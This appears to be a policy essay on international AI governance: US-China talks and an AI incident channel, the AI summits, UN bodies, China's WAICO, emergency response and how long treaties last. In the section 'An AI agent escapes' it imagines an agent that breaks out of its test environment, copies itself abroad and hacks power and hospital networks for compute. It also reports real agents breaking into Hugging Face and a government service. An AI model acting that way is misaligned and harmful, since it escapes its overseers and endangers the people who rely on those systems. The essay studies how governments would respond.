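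### From Beijing to Washington

Interest revived in April 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model more capable of carrying out cyberattacks than any before it. Trump visited Beijing the next month. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and that they would work to keep powerful models from "non-state actors". As Fudan University observes, focusing on terrorists and criminals let both governments avoid discussing their military rivalry.

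At first only China formally announced a dialogue on AI. Its foreign ministry said on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to launch government-to-government talks. The White House's fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), did not announce any. Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit*, which compared the two sides' announcements a week after the visit, did not list AI among the main issues either. Trump himself told reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", so the fact sheet may have left out the talks only because his staff preferred to advertise aircraft and farm sales.

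On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, began talks in New York with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, and its trade negotiator, Li Chenggang. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Greer said the talks excluded chip controls. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive, but Beijing did not say at the time whether it accepted the proposal.

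Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that evening, the White House published one in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next meeting by November, and open a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

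This time Beijing confirmed the agreement within hours. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Chinese statement also promised a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. China's foreign ministry called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference may be trivial, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, but it could matter in a crisis if an American official thought the channel covered only the most advanced systems.

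Chinese commentators expected the November talks to fill in the details. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will the November US-China AI Dialogue Discuss?"), by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew partly on people close to the Chinese negotiators. It listed the open questions as what counts as a major risk, which incidents governments must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report one. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department.

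### Shenzhen and the missing November meeting

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for more communication and coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control.

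Official statements do not establish whether the AI dialogue met that month. Bessent had promised in a speech on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Xinhua's account of the summit mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. Bessent mentioned no separate session when he described the summit's achievements the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

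Officials may have held the AI dialogue without announcing it. But Ng reports that China's Commerce Ministry announced the first meeting of another new body, the Board of Trade, held by video on 13 November. Both governments would have had good reason to say so if the AI dialogue had settled anything important.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes a stronger claim, reporting that Trump and Xi had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks confirm this, and it fits poorly with Trump's warning about regulation on the same day. The phrase may loosely describe something narrower. Without a text from either government, the report is not enough to establish that the two countries agreed on safety rules.

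Bessent described one new understanding, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This would go beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua reported only Xi's general remark about human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. If an officer approves the launch of 1,000 drones that then choose their own targets, the two governments could disagree about whether a human was involved.

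### An AI agent escapes

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on a Saturday night. The agent escapes its test environment, copies itself to rented servers in three countries and starts breaking into Chinese power and hospital networks to get more computing power. The company's engineers notice after six hours. By then Chinese officials have traced the attack to American servers, but they do not know whether a runaway program, a criminal gang or the US military is responsible.

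Parts of this have already happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A month earlier, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

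The table compares the US-Soviet arrangements with what Washington and Beijing have made public about their AI channel.

| | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China, AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | From 1971, unexplained or unauthorised nuclear incidents that could lead to war | "Serious" incidents, undefined |
| Recipients | Staffed terminals in both capitals | Not announced |
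| Time limit | Immediate | Prompt, with no stated deadline |
| Authority to answer | Heads of government | Not announced |
| Reason for honesty | Fear of nuclear war; each side could check many claims | Shared interest in stopping an attack; claims are hard to check |

#### When the Americans should call

After six hours, nobody knows whether the agent has harmed any patients or cut off any power. If serious damage triggers a warning, American officials might wait for proof of it. They should call at once if the trigger is an agent running outside its developer's control on foreign computers. This second rule is safer but would produce more false alarms, and each warning would reveal a company's mistake.

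In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and how to respond. One of them could therefore mistake a technical accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, expected the two sides to agree at most on basic terms at the first meeting, such as what counts as a frontier model. Defining that term would not settle when to send a warning, because a less advanced agent could also do serious damage if nobody stopped it.

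#### Who answers, and how fast

The company must first tell its own government. Even the shortest deadline in California's law, 24 hours, is far too long for this case. Suppose the agent controls 100 computers when the engineers discover it, and the number doubles every two hours. After 12 hours, the time Khrushchev's message took in 1962, it would control 6,400. After 24 hours it would control about 410,000.

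The American official who hears from the company then needs to know whom to call. Bessent's Treasury leads the talks, but other agencies deal with cyberattacks. In China, the foreign ministry, the internet regulator, the security services and He Lifeng's negotiators could all claim a role. It is already late on Sunday in Beijing, so a warning sent to a trade official's office may wait until Monday.

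Whoever answers the call must also have the authority to act on it. A Chinese duty officer could usefully confirm receipt, pass the agent's addresses to network defenders and ask the Americans to shut down particular servers. If the officer needs approval from top leaders for each reply, the failure of 2001 could recur. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a few technical replies that officers may send on their own authority, and leaving political questions, such as blame and retaliation, to the leaders.

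#### Why China should believe the warning

A government that had launched a cyberattack on purpose could also call it an accident. Suppose Chinese officials initially see a 30% chance that an attack is accidental. They believe Washington would send a warning in 80% of real accidents and a false one in 20% of deliberate attacks. A warning would then raise their estimate to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. If they thought Washington was equally likely to send a warning in either case, their estimate would stay at 30%.

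The contents of the warning can make it more believable. If the Americans share the agent's server addresses, the flaws it exploits and a way to block it, China will have the means to end the attack. A deliberate attacker would rarely share this information. If Chinese officials put the chance that one would at 5% instead of 20%, the probability they assign to the attack being an accident rises to about 87%.

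But the same information would show Chinese intelligence how the agent works and which weaknesses it can find, including some in American networks. The company might also fear lawsuits. Neither government has said what a warning must contain or how the recipient may use it.

The case becomes harder if the escaped agent runs on an open-weight Chinese model. The Chinese government might not know who downloaded the model, and the model's developer could not shut the agent down. The channel also connects only two countries. If the agent attacked a bank in São Paulo or a hospital in Delhi, the United States would have no duty under this arrangement to warn Brazil or India.

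### Whether the talks are worthwhile

The best argument for the talks is that a warning channel is a very small burden compared with the crisis it might prevent. ThePrint reports that Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, expected limited results from the September talks but thought that a way to share observations and monitor incidents together would be an important starting point. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts could make the stability between the two leaders more durable. If officials already know each other, they will spend less time in an emergency working out who is calling and whether to trust them.

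Some supporters of dialogue give a less cooperative reason for it. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, says that talking shows Washington where China is going with AI, where it is vulnerable, and how to exploit those vulnerabilities. Her argument may persuade American sceptics, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible, and China can learn about American weaknesses in the same meetings.

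Critics who call the talks symbolic can point to the talks' record. Geneva produced little and had no second round. Two and a half years later, the United States and China have a nuclear statement that neither can verify, a military understanding that neither has explained and an incident channel without a public definition of an incident. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* observed that the May summit's new Board of Trade left out AI, chips and other difficult subjects. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

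China may also value the dialogue mainly for what it adds to the wider relationship with the United States. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that after the Washington summit the foreign ministry called the dialogue "integral" to a stable relationship and repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance. If China does value the dialogue mainly for this reason, Beijing might suspend it over an unrelated dispute. In August 2022 it cancelled several military dialogues because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan.

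Exchanging test methods is one of the riskier parts of the talks, because such methods can also help a rival make its models more capable. A Chinese official, in turn, could see shared best practices as an American attempt to write the rules, since Bessent said in May that the United States would put "U.S. values" into its AI practices and spread them to the world. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could obstruct even that.

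The United States and China can set up an incident channel without exchanging test methods. At a minimum, each side needs a staffed office, a short list of events that require a call and a deadline measured in hours. Disclosing these would reveal almost nothing about either country's models. The two governments could then test the line with an invented incident, preferably at the weekend, and time the response. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could order such a test without settling their disagreement over regulation or chips.

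## AI summits, United Nations bodies and the Shanghai organisation

Indian and Brazilian officials had no say in what the US-Chinese incident channel covers, but they can take part in larger forums. Since 2023 governments have held four AI summits, set up two United Nations bodies and founded an organisation in Shanghai, mostly without accepting any duty to limit what their companies build.

### What a forum can and cannot do

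A forum can give governments shared facts, agreed definitions and standing contacts. If Chinese and American scientists sign the same account of a danger, neither government can easily dismiss it as the other's propaganda. If regulators define "loss of control" the same way, British officials will understand an Indian incident report. Officials who have met at a forum will also know whom to call.

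None of this changes what a government expects to gain by racing ahead. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that better-designed summits cannot resolve the conflict of interests between the main players. The United States sees no reason to restrain its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspectors who need access to confidential model weights. Many poorer countries care more about getting chips and data than about strict rules.

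Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after an AI crisis, much as Chernobyl led to new nuclear safety rules. But they find that reforms after a crisis work best when the institutions and experts are already in place. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was then almost thirty years old. A weak forum may therefore be worth keeping even if it achieves little between crises.

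### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed its declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. They took on no specific duties, but they commissioned the scientific assessment that became the International AI Safety Report.

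The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced a more precise statement with fewer signatories. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU named dangers such as AI that helps someone make biological weapons, or that escapes human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They also agreed to work on thresholds for deciding when such risks become severe. India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE endorsed the statement. China attended but did not endorse it, and Brazil did not endorse it either.

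At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu and the Emirati company G42, voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks. G42 published its framework the following February. No Emirati law required it to, so the summit probably changed the behaviour of a company in an emerging power.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, including China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and the UAE. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government wanted more on national security and on how governance would work in practice, while Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation.

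India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. More than 85 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. At the summit Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said the United States wanted the world to use "the American AI stack", meaning American chips and the models that run on them, according to *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* in India's World. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it contained only voluntary measures.

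| Summit | Emerging powers that endorsed the text | Western governments that refused | Catastrophic risk in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, UAE | None of those attending | The main subject |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, UAE | None of those attending | One of three sections, with specific dangers |
| Paris, 2025 | China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, UAE | United States, Britain | Not named; a short passage on safety |
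| New Delhi, 2026 | China, India, Brazil and others | None of the main ones | Not named; "secure and trusted AI" was one of seven themes |

#### Why the agenda moved towards access

Poorer countries had good reasons to want a different agenda. A government whose companies build no frontier models has little to contribute to discussions of how to test them. It may worry more about losing access to a model that its hospitals and banks already use. That worry became more realistic in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department briefly restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to India's World, Beijing also complained that the early summits neglected developing countries' priorities. These countries may soon stop attending summits that offer them nothing.

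The number of signatures tripled, but the passages on catastrophe disappeared. In the same period the danger became less hypothetical, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months after the New Delhi summit. When Washington and Beijing can both sign a text without changing any policy, other governments learn very little from their signatures about what either will do.

But emerging powers could support both access and safety. India and Indonesia had endorsed Seoul's list of dangers in a statement that also made promises on innovation and inclusion. The biggest change between the Seoul and Paris summits was the government in Washington. Switzerland, which is due to host the next summit in 2027, could propose the Seoul list again alongside the New Delhi promises on access to find out which governments object.

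The early summits also did a poor job of including emerging powers in technical work. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed a network of AI safety institutes to develop and compare tests. Kenya was the only developing country among them. China and India had both signed the Bletchley Declaration, but neither was a member of the network, which was the part of the process most likely to produce common tests.

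### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly includes every country that the summits left out. In August 2025 it agreed, without a vote, to create two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, which is meant to inform policy but not recommend any. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss the report and other questions. It ends with a summary by its two chairs, so no government has to agree to a text.

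UN Secretary-General António Guterres picked the panel from more than 2,600 candidates. No country may have more than two members, and the United States and China have two each. The Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 over strong American objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. European allies of the United States voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

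The panel had less than five months to prepare for the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, so it could offer only a preliminary report. It will also be hard for a yearly report to keep up with AI development. Between the vote in New York and the meeting in Geneva, Anthropic released Mythos, a model with new abilities in cyberattacks.

#### Two scientific assessments

The International AI Safety Report is the UN panel's closest counterpart. About 100 experts contribute to it under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the UN panel. The report covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on risks, so it can spend many pages on biological weapons or loss of control. The UN panel has to fit these subjects in alongside jobs, education, languages and economic development.

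The panel has a stronger claim than the safety report to speak for the whole world, because the General Assembly appointed it. Governments, including those of China and India, have nominated advisers to the report, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. The United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one, and now supports neither the report nor the panel.

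The safety report could supply the technical detail on catastrophic risk, and the panel could present the report's main findings to governments that had no part in the Bletchley summit. But if their conclusions about a danger differed, a government that disliked strict rules could cite whichever it preferred. Neither the report nor the panel can make companies hand over their test results.

A third assessment, the World Internet Conference report on frontier AI, comes from China. Two of its leaders were Chinese and the third was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Its contributors ranged from Huawei to the British Standards Institution. The report treats crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It finds that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks are still poorly understood, but it recommends testing for dangerous abilities before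 release and keeping a way to shut systems down. A British or American expert could accept most of that. Its writers stress that they represent no government.

#### The missing military half

The UN panel, the Dialogue and the World Internet Conference report all exclude military AI. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), by the centre's director Thomas Greminger, discusses a separate series of meetings on military AI led by the Netherlands and South Korea. The United States and China both endorsed the call for responsible use at the first meeting, in The Hague in 2023. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the outcome, and neither the United States nor China did. Greminger describes international efforts on AI so far as "mostly disjointed and reactive".

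### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international AI organisation, now called the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025. No country publicly announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more signed two weeks later, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August, WAICO had 38 signatories.

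SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists WAICO's first 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. They include Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Russia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Kenya and Serbia, which is a candidate for EU membership. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's population, but their populations add up to about 40%, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

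Of those 37 countries, only China, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya had signed the Bletchley declaration. Most of the others already had a vote in the General Assembly, but the Shanghai organisation gives them their first seat in a specialised AI body.

#### What members have agreed to

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the organisation's purpose as developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". A Council of members will make decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. Any state may join, and the Council can admit other states and international organisations as observers.

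SESEC describes three priorities for the organisation: training and technology for developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support for the UN. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists common technical standards and help for open-source AI. None of these functions requires a member to test its models, report incidents or admit inspectors.

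The organisation is also not yet fully working. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. China was the first of the 38 to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

China's offer is easier to measure, because Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. If these were all split evenly among the 37 other signatories, each would get about 27 a year. That could make a real difference to a ministry in Lesotho or Togo with hardly any AI specialists, but not to Brazil. Xi also announced regional cooperation centres and a weather-warning system that uses AI.

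In his speech, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, and in the same passage he urged countries to oppose "overstretching" national security, a complaint about American export controls (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that in China "human control" effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the internet regulator. A European government could support a rule that people must be able to shut an AI system down, but it would want to know who would hold that power and whether they could also use it to silence critics.

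#### India and the Gulf states stay out

India sent officials to the Shanghai conference but did not sign. India's World attributes this to concern about Chinese influence over critical technology and to the state of India-China relations. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an Indian opinion piece, warns that India could lose influence over AI rules that most of its BRICS partners are helping to write.

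India has stayed out of the organisation, but some of its start-ups still use Chinese AI. They develop a product on an American model and then switch to a Chinese open-weight one to save money. The Indian government budgeted 20 billion rupees for AI in the year to March 2026 but spent only 3.79 billion, so Indian alternatives may take a while.

Oman was the only Gulf monarchy to join. The UAE and Saudi Arabia need Washington's permission to import American chips, so they had an obvious reason to stay away, though neither has cited it.

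| | Bletchley declaration, 2023 | BRICS statement on AI, 2025 | Shanghai organisation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa | No | Yes | Yes |
| UAE | Yes | Yes | No |

The BRICS statement shows how much India and China can agree on when neither hosts a new institution. Leaders of the group, which by then included Indonesia and the UAE, adopted it in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance, respect for each country's sovereignty, and wider access to data, computing power and open-source models. They accepted that AI brings risks but proposed no limits on frontier models. The group had taken a similarly undemanding step in 2023, when it agreed to start an AI study group.

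The statement shows Western negotiators that India's refusal to join China's organisation does not mean it supports American AI policy. India and most European governments are closer to China than to the United States on the UN's role.

#### How Western governments responded

No Western government has joined the Shanghai organisation. By August the US government was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both the Chinese and American camps, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), an article on the trade site ChinaTechNews.

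In October China also invited the European Commission to join the organisation, according to unnamed sources cited by a Brussels news site and repeated in Zerkalo's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* (2026) ("China Has Invited the EU to Join an AI Alliance"). Full membership would be awkward for the EU, which would be associated with standards it might not control. Observer status would let its officials see draft standards early, with few drawbacks.

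### Do rival forums weaken the rules?

Critics of the Shanghai organisation fear that governments will "forum shop", choosing whichever body has the weakest requirements. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from the Slovak Asian-studies institute CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that the organisation can matter without replacing other forums. He says it can make China's approach to AI seem normal by training officials and setting technical standards, and its members can then promote that approach at the UN.

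On the more hopeful reading, a forum that offers poorer countries something useful will bring in governments that would otherwise not take part. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, mentions studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. If the organisation encouraged its members to test the models they import, it would make those models safer for everyone. She also warns that the organisation may mostly be a new label for projects that China already runs with individual countries.

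An example shows when each reading would be right. Suppose a Western-led forum offers a country AI access worth 6 but asks for safety tests that cost it 4, while the Shanghai organisation offers benefits worth 3 and asks for nothing.

- If only the Western forum exists, the country joins it, gains 2 and carries out the tests.
- If both exist and the country must choose, it joins the Shanghai organisation, gains 3 and carries out no tests.
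- If it can belong to both and the benefits do not overlap, it joins both, gains 5 and carries out the tests.
- If the Western forum never invited it, the Shanghai organisation costs the world no tests at all.

In this example, the harm comes from having to choose, as the American letter would require. Washington could instead make its own offer more valuable or open it to more countries. The letter makes more sense if its purpose is to protect American technology from China rather than to get more countries to test dangerous models.

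So far, there are also few rules that a country could escape by joining another organisation. The summit declarations are voluntary, the UN bodies cannot bind countries, and anyone who sells AI in Europe must follow EU law whichever organisations their government has joined. The critics' fear would become more serious if Western governments created a forum with binding safety rules. Brazil might then use the Shanghai organisation's offer to justify refusing those rules or to bargain for better terms.

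The organisation's technical standards will be the first real test of whether it helps reduce catastrophic risk. If they include methods for detecting dangerous abilities, and outsiders can compare those methods with Western ones, the two sides could recognise each other's results. If they cover only how AI agents and software connect, they will help Chinese companies sell their products without reducing that risk.

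### The emergency platform

The General Assembly has also considered how to respond once a disaster has begun. In 2021 Guterres proposed an "emergency platform" for global shocks that no single agency could handle, and he detailed it in a 2023 policy paper. The possible shocks included a pandemic, a deliberate or accidental release of a pathogen and a major failure in cyberspace.

Under his plan, the Assembly would give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene the platform after consulting the governments and bodies concerned. The platform would bring together states, UN agencies, development banks and companies for a limited time and ask each to promise specific help. It would not be a permanent institution and could not force anyone to act.

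If an AI agent disabled hospitals in a dozen countries in one day, the Secretary-General could call the affected governments, the model's developer and the large cloud companies to a meeting under rules that everyone had approved beforehand. Without those rules, diplomats might spend the first days arguing about who should chair the meeting and whether companies could attend.

Many governments disliked the idea that the UN Secretary-General could activate the platform. Some developing countries feared that it would bypass a state in crisis, and others thought it would intrude on the Security Council's role. American conservatives attacked it as a power grab, so the objections did not come only from emerging powers.

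The Pact for the Future, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024, asks the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response to "complex global shocks" within existing authorities and in consultation with member states. It contains no emergency platform, and it makes "national ownership and consent" guiding principles. Russia still wanted more protection for sovereignty and proposed an amendment against intervention in domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it.

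The loss was smaller than it may seem, because the Secretary-General can already invite governments to talk and bring threats to peace before the Security Council. The automatic part disappeared, meaning the agreed trigger, the list of participants and the permission to begin at once. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to settle these same details before an AI crisis. The details may matter more than the meeting's powers when an outbreak or a cyberattack doubles in size every few hours or days.

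Concern for sovereignty need not rule out such a measure. Each willing government could consent in advance for the kinds of emergency it chose. Brazil might accept an automatic meeting about a pandemic but not about a cyberattack, and the United States might do the reverse. This arrangement would have gaps, but it would not need the approval of all 193 UN members.

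## Commitments that outlast a change of government

Leaders cannot fully bind their successors, so a deal can fail even when both current governments want it. After the next election, a government can back out of a promise to join an emergency meeting, supply chips, lift sanctions or limit AI training.

Suppose an agreement costs a country 15 at the start, because it must close plants it cannot easily reopen, and then brings it 3 a year for ten years. If the agreement lasts, the country gains 15 overall. If the other side's next president ends it after three years, the country has received only 9 and loses 6 overall. It should therefore refuse the deal if it thinks the chance of such an early end is above about 71%.

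### Treaties, executive agreements and declarations

The United States is unusual in having two separate procedures for making binding agreements, and its presidents also make many promises that bind nobody.

| Form | Who approves it in the United States | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | Under its own exit rules, usually after a notice period; presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate |
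| Executive agreement | The president, usually with authority from majorities in both houses of Congress | Under its own exit rules; any law that Congress passed to carry it out stays in force |
| Political declaration | The president or an agency | At any time, without legal notice |

International law treats the first two forms as equally binding. Other countries have different procedures. Brazil's Congress must approve treaties, while India's cabinet can ratify them without a vote in Parliament.

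*Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compared 7,966 American treaties and executive agreements from 1982 to 2012. Nyarko estimated that a typical agreement had a 15% chance of ending within that period if it was a treaty, and a 50% chance if it was an executive agreement. Nyarko's explanation is that a president who makes the effort to win over the Senate probably means to keep the promise. But the "typical" case is a defence agreement, and only 1% of defence agreements were treaties, so the estimate relies heavily on how treaties fared in other fields.

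Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko counts an agreement as a failure even if it expired on schedule. In a random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, Koremenos found that most had an end date. A short term can make cooperation last longer. In 1962 Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares of the world's coffee exports, while African producers expected to grow. They could agree because the quotas were temporary. Governments renegotiated the quotas three times, Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% by 1983, and the cooperation lasted about 25 years.

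Nyarko's figures leave out political declarations. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* covers more than 3,000 American ones, but notes that the government did not collect them centrally or report them systematically to Congress. It is therefore hard to know how long they usually last, though the best-known example lasted less than three years.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, the EU, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal, but Barack Obama had no hope of winning two-thirds of the Senate, so his administration treated it as a political commitment rather than a treaty. Iran knew the risk, because 47 Republican senators had warned its leaders in an open letter in March 2015 that the next president could revoke the deal "with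 the stroke of a pen".

Iran had to act first. By January 2016 it had removed about 13,000 of its 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It had also shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. The United States and the EU lifted their main nuclear sanctions only after the IAEA had confirmed these steps. By American estimates, the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb had grown from two or three months to about a year.

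IAEA inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. In 2016 they twice found that Iran held slightly more heavy water than the deal allowed, and Iran shipped the excess abroad.

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored sanctions, including on foreign companies that did business with Iran. European governments still supported the deal, but their companies left Iran rather than lose access to the American market. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them step by step. In December 2020 its parliament passed a law ordering more enrichment and less inspection, which constrained Iranian negotiators too. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

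In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. In September Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the 2015 nuclear deal to bring back UN sanctions, which China and Russia refused to recognise. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

#### The memorandum of June 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an interim agreement under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). This time the United States let Iran sell its oil freely at once. But it only waived the sanctions rather than permanently ending them, as Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) explains, so a president could restore them quickly.

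Within a week the two sides disagreed about inspections. The head of the IAEA expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites soon, while Tehran said they could come only after a final deal (Associated Press, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026). Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites by 19 November, when the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The IAEA was also increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had never inspected, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

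Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring confused cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV. He was right that the bombing contributed, but Iran had already cut back inspections in 2021. Until inspectors return, nobody outside Iran can confirm how much enriched uranium is left or where it is.

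#### Did the withdrawal destroy trust, or was the deal too weak?

Supporters of the Iran nuclear deal say that Washington punished a country that was keeping its word, and so taught other governments not to trust the United States. Their best evidence is that when Joe Biden tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again. Biden's team could not give one. The talks also failed over other disputes, including an IAEA investigation into old uranium traces.

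There is less evidence that other governments drew the same lesson. Kim Jong Un met Trump in Singapore a month after the withdrawal, and India and the Gulf states have since made technology deals with Washington. Even Iran signed a new agreement with the president who had abandoned the old one, though it did so during a war and has not let inspectors in. Governments still seem to make deals with the United States but ask for more of the benefits early.

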